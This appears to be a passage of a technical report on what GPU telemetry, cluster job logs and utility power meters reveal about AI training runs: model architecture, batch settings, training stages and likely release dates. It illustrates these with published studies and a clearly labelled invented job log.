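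Three groups measured GPUs with external sensors instead of built-in counters. In 2022, Maia, Xiao and colleagues showed in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* that an observer who knew the batch size and input dimensions could infer a network's layout from the GPU's magnetic signal during a single request.

*Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents ModelSpy, which infers a model's architecture from a GPU's radio emissions. The researchers tested it on five consumer GPUs, using inference with 260 architectures that were not in its training data. It assigned 97.6% of the signal to the right type of layer and estimated 94.0% of the layers' settings correctly. Its reconstructions of complete layer sequences were less exact, needing an average of about 14 edits per 100 layers to correct. Accuracy in recognizing layers fell to about 70% when ModelSpy was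 trained on one generation of GPU and tested on another. Each test used a single GPU, and the researchers left models spread across several GPUs for future work.

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) examined a current language model, the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, running on one consumer GPU. From a distance, they could see how many tokens the model generated and how a larger batch slowed it down. They also detected faint traces of the weights, but concluded that recovering weights from a distance is not yet practical.

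ModelSpy and Kraken set a rough upper bound for what an observer could learn from ordinary telemetry, because they used far more frequent readings of much simpler workloads. In a model with 100 layers and a six-second training step, each layer would take an average of 30 milliseconds per forward or backward pass, even if one chip ran the whole model and processed the batch in one go. Telemetry read once a second would skip or blend about 33 of these passes between readings. An observer needs at least two readings per cycle to see a repeating pattern directly, so readings once a second can show training steps longer than two seconds but not the layers within them.

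| Study | Work observed | Readings per second | Models | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Training, inference and other work on GPUs | 1 | Training of models up to 70 billion parameters | New runs | 98.2% for training versus the rest |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | Inference on a GPU | 7 | 8 language models, up to about 3 billion parameters | Same models, new recordings | 89% for model family |
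| Tang and colleagues | Training on GPUs | 9 | 26 architectures, mostly image networks | Same architectures, new recordings | 93% for architecture |
| Gao and colleagues | Inference on CPUs | 1,000 | 1,152 architectures, up to 152 layers | New architectures | 99.75% for layer sequence |
| Xiao and colleagues | Inference on a GPU | 10,000 after filtering | 260 architectures | New architectures | 97.6% for layer type |
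| Gargiulo and Kulp | Training, inference and other work on a GPU | 10 million | 17 language models, 4 to 21 billion parameters | New models | 97% for kind of work |

The percentages measure different things. Choosing among 26 known architectures is much easier than reconstructing an unknown one, and correctly identifying a workload as training reveals nothing about the model's design.

### Batch size, sequence length and parallelism

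A rival would also want to know a training run's settings. If it knew the batch size, for example, it could estimate the number of active parameters from the step period.

*LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides the best data so far on how such settings affect power. The team recorded each chip's power ten times a second in 1,788 fine-tuning runs and 405 inference runs. Most of the fine-tuning used four identical GPUs in one computer. The researchers varied model size, batch size, sequence length (how many tokens of text the model processes as one piece) and parallelism (how the chips divide the work). They also varied how often the software saved checkpoints and how many micro-batches (portions of a batch small enough to fit in memory) it processed before each optimizer update.

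Each setting left a mark on the power readings:

| Setting | Where it mainly shows |
|---|---|
| Model size | Power level and length of each step |
| Model architecture | Shape of the rise and fall within a step |
| Batch size | Power level and length of each micro-batch |
| Sequence length | Length of the forward and backward passes |
| Number format | Length of the two passes and the difference in power between them |
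| Parallelism | How power differs from chip to chip |
| Micro-batches per update | Number of smaller cycles within a step |
| Checkpoint frequency | Spacing of longer dips in power |

An observer could probably work out the settings in the last two rows from a clear recording by counting cycles and timing the dips. The other settings are harder to tell apart because a bigger model, a bigger batch and longer sequences all tend to raise power and lengthen the step. Once the chips approach their power limit, extra work lengthens the step but barely raises power. A large training run usually keeps its chips near that limit, so an observer would learn little about the model's size from the power level.

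Wang and colleagues use the data in the opposite direction from a spy: they start from known settings and predict power and energy. They estimate the computation in one training step, F, as

F ∝ A × B × (N × S + κ × L × d × S²).

A is the number of micro-batches per update, B the number of sequences in each micro-batch, S the sequence length in tokens, and N the number of active parameters. The second term in the brackets covers attention and depends on the number of layers L, the model width d, and a constant κ. In one set of fine-tuning runs on the H200, F accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the energy consumed per step.

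An observer could try to estimate F from energy. After calibration on similar hardware and software, this might replace some of the guesswork about utilization, but it would not reveal the settings. When sequences are short, the attention term is small and F is roughly proportional to N × (A × B × S), or active parameters times tokens per step. As with the step period, the observer would still need the batch size to find the number of parameters.

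The shape of the power signal might help to distinguish batch size, sequence length, model size and parallelism, because attention compute grows with the square of the sequence length and parallelism changes how power differs between chips. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have recovered these settings from LLM-PowerTrace. Every recording comes with its true settings, so attempts to infer them would be easy to score.

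### From laboratory models to frontier runs

None of these researchers has published a test on a frontier-scale training run. The largest training jobs in Rahman and Tajdari's collection used eight chips, and the fictional job 48213 used 16,384. Most of the architecture studies observed inference instead of training, on models that fit on one chip.

In some ways, a frontier run would be harder to identify from telemetry. Engineers divide a large model among many chips, so each chip's telemetry reflects only part of it, and they can divide the optimizer's work too. Beam's parameters and optimizer values came to about 1 gigabyte per chip if spread evenly, which an H200 could read and rewrite in under half a millisecond at its memory speed of 4.8 terabytes per second. For a 4-billion-parameter model on a single H200, with the same 12 bytes per parameter, the update would take about 20 milliseconds.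 The dip that identifies training in the laboratory could therefore be about 50 times shorter in a run like Beam's. The pauses while chips wait for one another's results would probably be easier to see, but single-chip experiments don't include them.

In other ways, scale would help the observer. A large run repeats nearly the same step many times. At 16 million tokens per batch, Llama 3.1 405B would have needed about a million steps to get through its data, and over that many repetitions, random noise in the readings would largely average out. A host could also compare thousands of chips doing the same job, using the scheduler record to identify exactly which chips those were.

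A classifier trained on 26 architectures assigns any new model to one of those 26, however long the recording. These classifiers are therefore least suited to identifying unfamiliar designs, which would be the most valuable discovery for a competitor. They could be more useful for ruling out architectures. For example, a host could make reference recordings of several open models on its own chips. If a customer's run resembled only the mixture-of-experts models, the host would have some evidence that the customer's model was also a mixture of experts.

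### Is telemetry "privacy-preserving"?

Rahman and Tajdari call their nine counters "privacy-preserving" because the counters record physical effects without access to weights, training data or hyperparameters. Gargiulo and Kulp use the same term for this telemetry. The label matters for inspections because a developer may be more willing to accept monitoring if it expects the inspector to learn only whether training is happening.

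The claim is correct about access, since a log of power and temperature does not contain a model's weights. Inferring the weights from such a log also looks unrealistic at one reading a second, because a chip running at the speed that Meta reported for Llama performs about 400 trillion operations between readings. Horvath and colleagues had millions of readings a second, but in their long-distance demonstration they targeted a single weight and assumed they already knew seven of its neighbors.

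Rahman and Tajdari's nine signals include three that other experiments used to identify models or parts of their architecture. Chaudhuri and colleagues identified layers and attention heads from two of them, power and temperature. Another experimenter identified a neighbor's language model from the third, the traffic between chip and host computer. The numbers of layers and heads are hyperparameters, so a log can reveal hyperparameters even though the counters don't measure them directly.

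Taking one reading a second instead of seven would probably not prevent someone from identifying the model. The models in *Energon* differed in their typical power level and in how quickly they warmed the chip over two minutes. These patterns are slow, so 120 readings would probably capture most of what 840 did. But nobody appears to have repeated the experiment at the lower rate, and the original covered only small models from a known list.

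Memory use reveals something without any classifier. The chips must hold at least one copy of the model, so

total parameters ≤ chips × memory used per chip ÷ bytes per parameter.

The sample telemetry in this report shows 71 gigabytes of memory in use per chip. On a single computer with eight such chips, training software that stores 12 bytes per parameter could hold a model of at most 47 billion parameters. This limit is useful to someone watching a rival's small trial runs. For all 16,384 chips of job 48213, the same calculation gives a limit of 97 trillion parameters, which is too high to rule out any plausible model size.

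A memory reading taken just after the model loads, before working data fills the chips, could give a tighter limit on the model's size. The observer would still have to guess how many copies of the model the chips held. *GPU Memory and Utilization Estimation for Training-Aware Resource Management* (2026) addresses the reverse problem, estimating a small job's memory use from its architecture so that a scheduler can find room for it. Inferring architecture from memory use is harder because many combinations of architecture and batch size use the same amount of memory.

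Rahman and Tajdari's claim is stronger as a comparison. The main software alternative they discuss reads detailed performance counters from inside the chip and makes programs take at least 13 times as long. Nine slow counters add almost no overhead and expose less about individual operations. Their other term, "content-agnostic", describes these counters better. The evidence supports a promise that an inspector with such a log won't obtain the weights, but not that the inspector will learn nothing about the model's design.

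NVIDIA's response to Chaudhuri and colleagues also treats telemetry as sensitive. The company said customers should disable it in more security-sensitive uses, such as chips that several customers share and confidential computing, which is meant to shield a customer's work from others with access to the machine. It added that it was evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose. Chaudhuri and colleagues were concerned with a stranger on the same chip, and a simple fix is to withhold the readings from that person. This would not work against a host that needs the readings to keep its machines running, or an inspector who needs them to check a declaration.

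## What job logs reveal about training progress and release dates

An observer with a scheduler log often doesn't need a classifier, because the jobs in an AI project differ greatly in size. Because a log covers months rather than the seconds or minutes of a laboratory recording, it can also show how a project is going and roughly when it will end. It records time and effort, but not how good the model is.

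### Logs that operators have published

Several operators have published logs from clusters that train language models. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* counts the interruptions to Meta's training run over 54 days. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes jobs at the company that created TikTok. Two logs from 2026 each follow one project. *SAKURAONE* covers a Japanese medical model, and Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* covers Solar Open, a South Korean mixture-of-experts model with 102 billion parameters.

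| Log | Period | Chips | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | March–August 2023 | 4,704 A100s in two clusters | 1.09 million jobs, with times, end states, chips requested and working directory; telemetry every 15 seconds; error messages |
| Meta | 54 days of Llama 3.1 405B's pretraining | Up to 16,384 H100s | 466 interruptions, with causes |
| ByteDance | Three months | 9,600 in each of its two main runs | Incidents among 778,135 jobs, sorted by symptom |
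| SAKURAONE | December 2024–March 2025 | About 800 H100s | Job sizes, durations, end states and utilization |
| Lablup | August–December 2025 | 504 B200s | 224 jobs on more than one node, 523 checkpoints, automatic retries; telemetry every 30 seconds |

Some operators hold more than metadata. For example, *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) used a log of 500 training jobs that included each job's code.

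Meta and ByteDance were recording their own models on their own clusters, but more companies had access to Solar Open's records. Upstage developed the model, SK Telecom ran the cloud service, Lablup provided the scheduling software, NVIDIA the hardware and VAST Data the storage. All five pooled their readings in one monitoring system, which helped them find out why training took more than eight hours to start, a fault that hadn't appeared in tests on two to four nodes. Lablup describes no misuse of the records, but under such an arrangement several companies can end up with access to one developer's training history.

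### Finding the training run

On the newer Shanghai cluster, pretraining made up 3.2% of the jobs but used 94.0% of the chip-hours, while evaluation made up 92.9% of the jobs and used 0.8% of the chip-hours. *SAKURAONE* reports a similar pattern. Jobs on a single eight-chip node made up 76.9% of the total and used 1.8% of the chip-hours, while jobs on 17 or more nodes made up 3.3% and used 73.3%. A rival who sorted such a log by chip-hours would find the training run at the top.

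The Shanghai researchers had job and team names to help them classify jobs. An outsider might not have these names, and a cautious developer could make them uninformative. But an outsider could still classify many jobs by size alone. Pretraining jobs often used more than 100 chips, while evaluation jobs typically used fewer than four. Debugging jobs came in all sizes, so they are harder to recognize, but they made up only 1.7% of the jobs whose error messages the researchers collected from the newer cluster.

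A single job's duration is a poorer guide. Fewer than 5% of the Shanghai laboratory's pretraining jobs lasted more than a day, because failures kept cutting them short. A competitor would need the whole series of linked jobs to tell how long a training run lasted.

### Is the run in trouble?

About 40% of the jobs in the Shanghai log failed, mostly because of programming mistakes that stopped them within minutes. Faults in the hardware, network or storage caused only 11% of the failures but accounted for more than 82% of the chip-hours used by failed jobs. In *SAKURAONE*, 16.9% of jobs failed, and they used 0.3% of all chip-hours. A rival would therefore learn little from the overall failure count and would do better to look only at the largest jobs.

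Large training runs stop often, even when they are going well. Meta had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or one every 2.8 hours on average. Of these, 419 were unplanned, and Meta traced about 78% of the unplanned ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. It still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, and ByteDance reached 97% in a three-month run.

Normal failure rates also vary widely. Per 10,000 chips, Meta had about five interruptions a day, while ByteDance resolved about two incidents a day in its three-month run of a dense model and about four in a one-month run of a mixture-of-experts model. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a Meta figure for 1,024-chip jobs that is equivalent to about 30 a day at the same scale. The companies counted somewhat different things, but a rival couldn't conclude that a run was in trouble just because it failed ten times a day.

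A change within one run is more informative, but a rival can misread it. Failures became more frequent late in both ByteDance runs, which Wan and colleagues attribute partly to new code for training on long texts. A rival might have thought the project was failing when it was actually approaching the final stages of pretraining.

Some restarts don't appear in the scheduler log. The fictional job 48213 used as many chips as Meta did and ran for 160 hours, more than 50 times Meta's average interval between interruptions. A real job like this would probably have restarted many times internally. ByteDance's software, for example, can bring in spare machines or new code without resubmitting the whole job.

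End states are unreliable too:

- **Cancelled:** These jobs used 73.5% of the chip-hours in *SAKURAONE*. Its engineers set a generous maximum number of steps, watched the results and stopped a job when it had converged or become unproductive. "Cancelled" could therefore mean success.
- **Node failure:** ByteDance often saves up code changes and applies them the next time a machine fails. The log entry might then hide a change of plan behind a hardware fault. Of all the incidents ByteDance recorded, 17.3% were deliberate restarts to change code or data.
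- **Repeated failure:** Lablup's scheduler retried failed jobs automatically, usually 11 minutes apart. Twelve series of retries produced 73 attempts, and only four series ended in success. If too few nodes were working, every attempt failed for the same reason, so a long column of failures could have a single cause.

### Reading one run line by line

The invented log below covers the training run that includes job 48213. The entries about data written come from the host's storage system, because the scheduler log doesn't list checkpoints as separate jobs.

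```
2026
1-26 Jun        312 jobs on 8 to 512 chips, most under 2 hours
29 Jun          job 46620 starts on 16,384 chips
from 29 Jun     6 TB written to storage every 2 h 10 min
8 Aug           job 47602 continues 47540, not the latest, 47571
every week      60 to 90 jobs on 1 to 4 chips, submitted together
from 9 Sep      6 TB written to storage every 3 h 20 min
20 Sep          job 48330 cancelled after 11 days on 16,384 chips
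22 Sep-25 Oct   13,312 chips in many small jobs, 3,072 in one job
26 Oct          12,288 chips idle
26 Oct-1 Nov    1,150 jobs on 1 to 8 chips
from 2 Nov      one job on 256 chips, running day and night
from 12 Nov     the same kind of job on 6,144 chips
```

A rival who saw small tests in a lab's job logs for June would probably take them as preparation for a new model. ByteDance, for example, starts pretraining with a small warm-up stage to check changes to its methods. But a research team could produce similar entries all year without starting a large run.

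**The jump to 16,384 chips** is much stronger evidence, although a benchmark can also fill a cluster. *SAKURAONE* reports that a standard test, which pretrains a model the size of GPT-3, took 42 minutes on 768 chips. A job that still occupies the whole cluster after several days is therefore unlikely to be a benchmark. The start date also gives the rival a rough deadline. Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than about nine months are uneconomical, so this one should end before April 2027.

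**Regular checkpoints.** Steady writes to storage show that the run hasn't silently frozen. In Solar Open's run, the chips were more than 99% busy except for brief dips every 2 hours and 13 minutes, which coincided exactly with the writes. Each of the 60 nodes wrote about 20 gigabytes per checkpoint, or 1.2 terabytes in all. Dividing by 12 bytes per parameter, as suggested earlier for Beam, gives 100 billion parameters, close to the true 102 billion.

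The checkpoint interval can reveal the stage of training. Upstage saved Solar Open every 2.2 hours while training on sequences of about 4,000 tokens. The interval rose to 3.3 hours at 32,000 tokens, because each step took longer, and fell to 1.4 hours at 100,000. A rival would read the change on September 9 as a move to longer texts, which usually comes late in pretraining. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a report on a model for Indian languages, the long-text stage took 14% of the chip-hours before fine-tuning. But the log would look the same if an engineer had simply decided to save less often. Some runs may have no visible interval, since ByteDance's system can save the model's state at every step with almost no slowdown.

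On August 8, the developer returned to the state that job 47540 had left and threw away the work of job 47571. The rollback could have followed either a loss spike, which is a sudden and lasting rise in the model's prediction error, or a change to the training software, so a rival who assumes a spike might be wrong. The Shanghai engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint when they saw a loss spike. ByteDance's engineers also roll back a few steps on purpose after making the training software faster, to check that the new version reproduces the old results exactly. Over the two main runs, such improvements raised utilization by 25% and 58%.

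Telemetry might distinguish the two explanations. If each training step took less time after the rollback, the software had probably improved. If the developer had discarded several days of work, a real problem would be more likely.

**Weekly evaluations.** Dozens of small jobs submitted at the same time are probably tests of a new checkpoint. The submission times would show a rival how often the developer was checking its progress. Start times are a less reliable guide because the Shanghai laboratory gave evaluation jobs low priority, so they waited longest for chips. A burst of activity might only mean that some chips had become free.

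If no other large pretraining job follows the cancellation on September 20, the most likely explanation is that pretraining has ended. The rival should wait a while before relying on this, because a gap in the log may just mean that someone else is using the machines. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes how the model's developers had to queue after every interruption once their cluster opened to other users.

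In the mixed jobs that follow, 4.3 chips run small jobs for every chip in the large one. This ratio is within the range Reflection used for Beam's reinforcement learning, but a developer could produce the same pattern by generating artificial training text with one model while fine-tuning another.

Reinforcement learning is also easy to miss when it is much smaller than Beam's. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, it took 763 of about 53,000 chip-hours, or 1.4%. Stages can also overlap. In *SAKURAONE*, the medium-sized jobs that probably mark the start of fine-tuning became more common from mid-February 2025, while large pretraining jobs continued until early March.

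**Idle chips and many evaluation jobs** together suggest that the developer has finished a model and is testing it thoroughly. Idle chips alone would be weak evidence, because maintenance or a delay to the next project would also leave chips idle. A tiny job might reveal more. In the Indian-language project, converting the finished model to an 8-bit format took only eight chip-hours. Developers do this to reduce the cost of running a model, so a rival who recognized the job would know that someone was about to use the model.

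A job that runs day and night on 256 chips is probably running inference for employees or outside testers. If it grows to 6,144 chips, a rival would expect a launch, though the extra load could also come from the company's own staff or from an older model that is gaining users. An increase this large might also be visible in the site's power draw. If the host saw no growth, a launch would still be possible, because a developer may serve customers from another site, as the Shanghai laboratory did. Its log contains no serving jobs.

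### From the end of training to release

The end of pretraining is one of the easiest dates to read from a log, but the time between then and release varies by months. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it in March 2023, according to *How useful is the information you get* by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. Redwood thinks companies now release models fairly soon after finishing training and evaluation, mainly because of competition.

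The release of GPT-5.5 supports this view. On March 24, 2026, news reports said that an OpenAI model code-named Spud had recently finished pretraining. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) announced the release on April 23. OpenAI's Greg Brockman later confirmed that GPT-5.5 was Spud, which some observers had considered unlikely because they thought a month was too short for the remaining training and tests.

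Meta released Muse Spark, code-named Avocado, at least 14 weeks after pretraining it. Pretraining had finished by the end of December 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The Decoder's *Meta's internal memo signals AI comeback after rocky year* describes a memo that called Avocado the company's most capable pretrained model. But the model trailed its competitors in internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing, and Meta postponed a release planned for March. Meta launched it on April 8, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). A job log from the end of December would have shown that pretraining was complete, but not how the model would do in those tests.

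Anthropic released its Mythos models in stages. Fortune (2026) found a leaked draft on March 26 stating that training of Claude Mythos was complete. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview came out on April 7, but only selected organizations could use the model. Fable 5, which Fortune (2026) called the first widespread release of a model from the same class, came out on June 9.

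For Solar Open, outsiders can compare a job log with the report's publication date. Lablup's data run into December 2025, while training was under way, and the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) appeared in January.

| Model | Last known training date | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Pretraining ended about August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Solar Open | Still training in December 2025 | Report in January 2026 | Less than 2 months |
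| Muse Spark | Pretraining ended by late December 2025 | April 8, 2026 | At least 14 weeks |
| GPT-5.5 | Pretraining ended shortly before March 24, 2026 | April 23, 2026 | At least 30 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Training ended by March 26, 2026 | April 7, 2026, to selected organizations | At least 12 days |
| Fable 5, first public model of the Mythos class | Mythos finished by March 26, 2026 | June 9, 2026 | At least 75 days after Mythos finished |

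The dates don't all mark the same event. Some refer only to pretraining, which is one stage of training, while the leaked Mythos draft referred to training as a whole. Most of the gaps are minimums because the news came out after the work had finished. Epoch AI also finds that training often ends weeks or months before a public announcement.

### A worked forecast

Suppose a rival reads the invented log to predict the release date and sees pretraining end on September 20. In the most comparable recent cases, the gap between the end of pretraining and release was about one month for GPT-5.5 and a little over three months for Muse Spark. Both figures are minimums, so the rival rounds the longer one up to four months and expects a release between October 20, 2026 and January 20, 2027. A delay as long as GPT-4's would push the release to late April.

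The mixed jobs continue until October 25. If they were reinforcement learning, the model wasn't finished before then, so the rival can rule out the first few days of the window.

Estimating a release date depends on how long outside testers usually have a model before launch. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected published dates using an AI model and some manual checking. The earliest outside access with a published date came 7 days before launch for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 11 for Claude Opus 4.5, 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, 21 for GPT-5.5 and 28 for GPT-5. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks.

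If the 256-chip job that started on November 2 is serving outside testers, a lead time of one to four weeks puts the release between November 9 and 30. The large increase in inference on November 12 then suggests that the launch is close. Published figures on how far ahead companies set up inference for a launch don't seem to exist, so the rival can't calculate a new end date for that range. It knows only that the release hasn't happened yet and that keeping thousands of chips idle until customers arrive is expensive.

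| Date | New evidence | Forecast window | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 20 | Pretraining ends | October 20 – January 20 | 92 days |
| October 26 | Mixed jobs end; evaluations multiply | October 26 – January 20 | 86 days |
| November 2 | Small, continuous inference job starts | November 9 – November 30 | 21 days |
| November 12 | Inference grows to 6,144 chips | November 12 – November 30 | 18 days |

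Almost all the improvement comes from one guess about who is using 256 chips. The log doesn't identify the people sending requests, who could be employees. Anthropic put an early version of Mythos into internal use on February 24, 2026, six weeks before the limited release and 15 weeks before Fable 5. The same intervals counted from November 2 would give release dates of December 14 and February 15, both well outside the 18-day window.

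There are also too few cases to say how often such a forecast would be right, so the evidence doesn't justify calling the 18-day window a 90% range. The window is still narrow enough to help a competitor choose its own launch date.

### Releases that the log can't predict

Developers abandon some models. The gaps above come only from models that reached users, so they don't show how often a completed training run never leads to a release. Published accounts of training often leave out failed attempts too. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, for example, excludes discarded runs, retries and experimental branches from its chip-hours. A host's log would include them all, but until the developer abandoned a model, its entries might look just like those of a model that was later released.

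Safety concerns can delay the public release of a finished model. Anthropic initially considered Mythos-class models too dangerous to release generally because they were so good at finding security weaknesses. *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Anthropic developed the Fable models to make that level of capability more widely available. Building and testing safeguards may take few chips, so a job log could show little activity during the period that determines the release date.

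A company may also keep a successful model to itself. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI kept o1, an early model trained to reason at length, secret for ten months. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that some important systems may never become public, because a firm whose AI speeds up its own research has a strong incentive to guard it. Heavy internal use would look like the inference build-up before a launch, so a rival could keep expecting a release when none is planned.

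Frequent updates can also make a correct forecast useless. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 came six weeks after GPT-5.4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated September 1, twelve weeks after Fable 5. If a developer releases a model every six weeks, anyone can predict at least one release in a 92-day window without seeing a log. The log is more useful for guessing which release will contain a newly pretrained model. That matters more to a competitor planning its own launch or a trader betting on the date.

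## What power meters outside the data center reveal

An electricity company measures the power entering a data center. A large training run draws power that rises and falls with every training step, so a company with a fast enough meter can time the steps without the job logs or chip telemetry collected inside the data center.

### Why power follows the training steps

Power draw rises and falls rhythmically because the chips work in lockstep. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describes this pattern using measurements from a large production job on racks of H100s. Each chip draws close to its maximum rated power while it calculates, and its draw can fall almost to idle while it waits for the other chips' results.

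In a training run, all the chips' power use dips at the same time, so the total swing grows in proportion to the number of chips. Dips from thousands of unrelated jobs would come at different moments and largely cancel out. According to *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), an H100's power use can fall by 80% almost instantly, and a job on 50,000 chips might fall from 35 MW to 7 MW each time the chips pause to send results. Developers can make the dips shallower by sending some results while the chips are still calculating. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) uses an average drop of 30%, based on published measurements.

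Choukse and colleagues found most of the variation at 0.2 to 3 hertz, where each cycle lasts between a third of a second and five seconds. A billing meter that reports every 15 minutes averages out this variation. But many utilities also have phasor measurement units, grid sensors that typically report 30 or 60 times a second. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) rates these sensors as highly effective between about 0.1 and 2 hertz, which covers training steps of half a second to ten seconds.

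### A year of readings from one data center

The most detailed field evidence comes from Dominion Energy, a utility based in Virginia. In July 2025, after one transmission line went out of service, the power on another began to swing by 10–15 MW and set off overload alarms. *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior* (Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) traced the swings, which had looked like grid instability, to a data center rated at 100 MW.

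Sensor readings from four substations showed a 0.4-hertz oscillation that was strongest at one of the data center's two supply connections. The relationship between changes in power and voltage confirmed that the data center was the source. A full day of readings showed the same oscillation at the site before the outage. The outage had only pushed more of the site's power through a single line, and it looked like the cause because the oscillation had paused shortly beforehand.

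Mishra and colleagues then went back through about a year of readings, to when the connection entered service in June 2024. They found three main rhythms, each lasting at least several days at a time:

| Rhythm | Time per cycle | When it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 hertz | 1.4 seconds | Mid-June to early September 2024, and never again |
| 0.2 hertz | 5 seconds | The most common afterwards; it drifted in December 2024 and was steady in 2025 |
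| 0.4 hertz | 2.5 seconds | Nearly a year after start-up |

The study doesn't report what the data center was running. If it was training models, each cycle could be one training step, and a change of rhythm could mean that the developer had started a new run, or had changed the batch size, added chips or sped up the software in the same run. Since 0.4 Hz is exactly twice 0.2 Hz, the last rhythm might also be the same five-second step with two similar dips in it.

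The size of the swings is a poor guide to the number of chips. If the site used H100s and each shed 80% of its 700 watts, a 10–15 MW swing would take 18,000 to 27,000 chips. If each shed only 30%, it would take 48,000 to 71,000.

The signal weakens quickly with distance. The nearest power plant, with a capacity of 700 MW, showed no noticeable response because the power swings had spread over several lines and transformers. An observer therefore needs readings taken near a site to track its swings, and those readings normally belong to the utility.

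### Detecting training from a site's total power

Dominion could not check whether the rhythms it observed came from training. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) avoided this problem by simulating sites whose workloads they knew. They used the power draw of a whole site, whereas earlier experiments had used probes on single chips.

The simulated training runs follow a model that Ko and Zhu built to study grid stability. Steps repeat at 0.5 to 1.5 hertz. The chips calculate for 55–80% of each step, and power drops by about 30% for the rest of the step. At each site, one large job, either training or inference, accounted for 90% of the peak AI power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs shared the rest, so the detector had to pick out the main job's rhythm among weaker ones.

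Real training steps vary in length, because one overheated chip or congested link can slow the whole run for hours. Kimpson and colleagues' program cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping 16-second pieces and measures the strength of each frequency from 0.3 to 1.7 hertz in each piece. It then looks for a strong frequency that changes only gradually from one piece to the next, because a search for a single fixed frequency would miss a rhythm that drifts.

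The alarm threshold was set so that 1% of recordings without a large training run would trigger it. With a meter taking 20 readings a second, the program detected every training run whose rhythm was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% of those that drifted the most. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift.

Detection works with a fairly slow meter. It stayed near 100% at two readings a second but fell to 33% at one. Averaging each reading over a full second cut detection about as much, to 32%, even on the fast meter.

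A meter fast enough to detect training may still be too slow to time the steps. At two readings a second, a 1.4-hertz rhythm produces the same readings as a 0.6-hertz one. The program would correctly report training, but an observer would think each step took 1.7 seconds instead of 0.7. Dominion's sensors, which take 30 or more readings a second, would not have this problem.

These results need some caution:

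- **The data are simulated.** Owners of large sites keep their measurements private, so Ko and Zhu could compare their model only with public power traces and engineers' experience. Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference part themselves and haven't checked it against recordings.
- **Other work can have a rhythm.** Processing a large batch of requests in lockstep might trigger the alarm too. A single A100 chip also produced a rhythm of 0.31–0.45 hertz through its own power controls, a range that includes Dominion's 0.4 hertz. However, thousands of separate controllers would drift out of time with one another, so they probably don't explain a swing of 10 MW.
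- **Some training steps are longer.** Llama 3.1 405B's steps took about six seconds, or 0.17 hertz, which is below the range the program searches. So is Dominion's most common rhythm, though weaker echoes at multiples of it might fall inside. Extending the range downward would require longer pieces of recording.
- **False alarms add up.** A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so a 1% rate means about three false alarms a day at a site with no large training run. An inspector would have to wait for repeated detections.

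### What the step period adds to an estimate of size

Suppose that an observer knows that a training run uses 50,000 chips, assumes that each achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, as Meta reported for Llama, and sees the power dip every 2.5 seconds. One step takes

50,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 2.5 = 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

By the same rule as C ≈ 6ND, dividing by six gives

active parameters × tokens per batch ≈ 8 × 10¹⁸.

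A batch of 16 million tokens would imply about 520 billion active parameters, and a batch of 64 million about 130 billion. Both batch sizes are plausible, so the step period alone leaves a fourfold range in the parameter estimate.

The observer can narrow the range by counting steps. If the rhythm continues for 60 days, the run takes about 2.1 million steps, regardless of the number of chips or their speed. That amounts to 33 trillion training tokens with 16-million-token batches, or 133 trillion with 64-million-token batches. The larger total is more than five times as many tokens as Beam used. A rival who doubted that the developer had so much data would consider the smaller batch and the larger model more likely.

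That judgment could be wrong, since the developer may reuse data or generate artificial text. But the step period gives the rival a new way to test a guess. Chip-hours alone only connect the parameter count to the number of training tokens. The step period connects both to the batch size, so the rival can guess any one of the three and check whether the implied values for the other two are believable.

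The parameter estimate also depends on identifying which cycle in the power trace is the training step. When Jensen and colleagues reused the trace from Choukse and colleagues, they found that the deepest dips came about 22 seconds apart, with faster variation between them. If a step actually took 2.5 seconds, treating the 22-second cycle as the step would make the estimate almost nine times too high.

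### Smoothing the swings

Utilities want to reduce these swings to protect their equipment. Power grids have natural frequencies at which small, repeated disturbances can build up. Distant regions of the grid can oscillate against each other below about 1 hertz, and neighboring generators can do so between roughly 1 and 2.5 hertz. From about 7 hertz upward, the shafts of large turbines can twist back and forth until the metal fatigues. Zhang and Rose (2026), who work for the Texas grid operator, say in *Large Electronic Load Sub-Synchronous Oscillation (LEL-SSO) Power Variation Challenges and Discussion* that rapid power changes from AI training have already occurred in the field.

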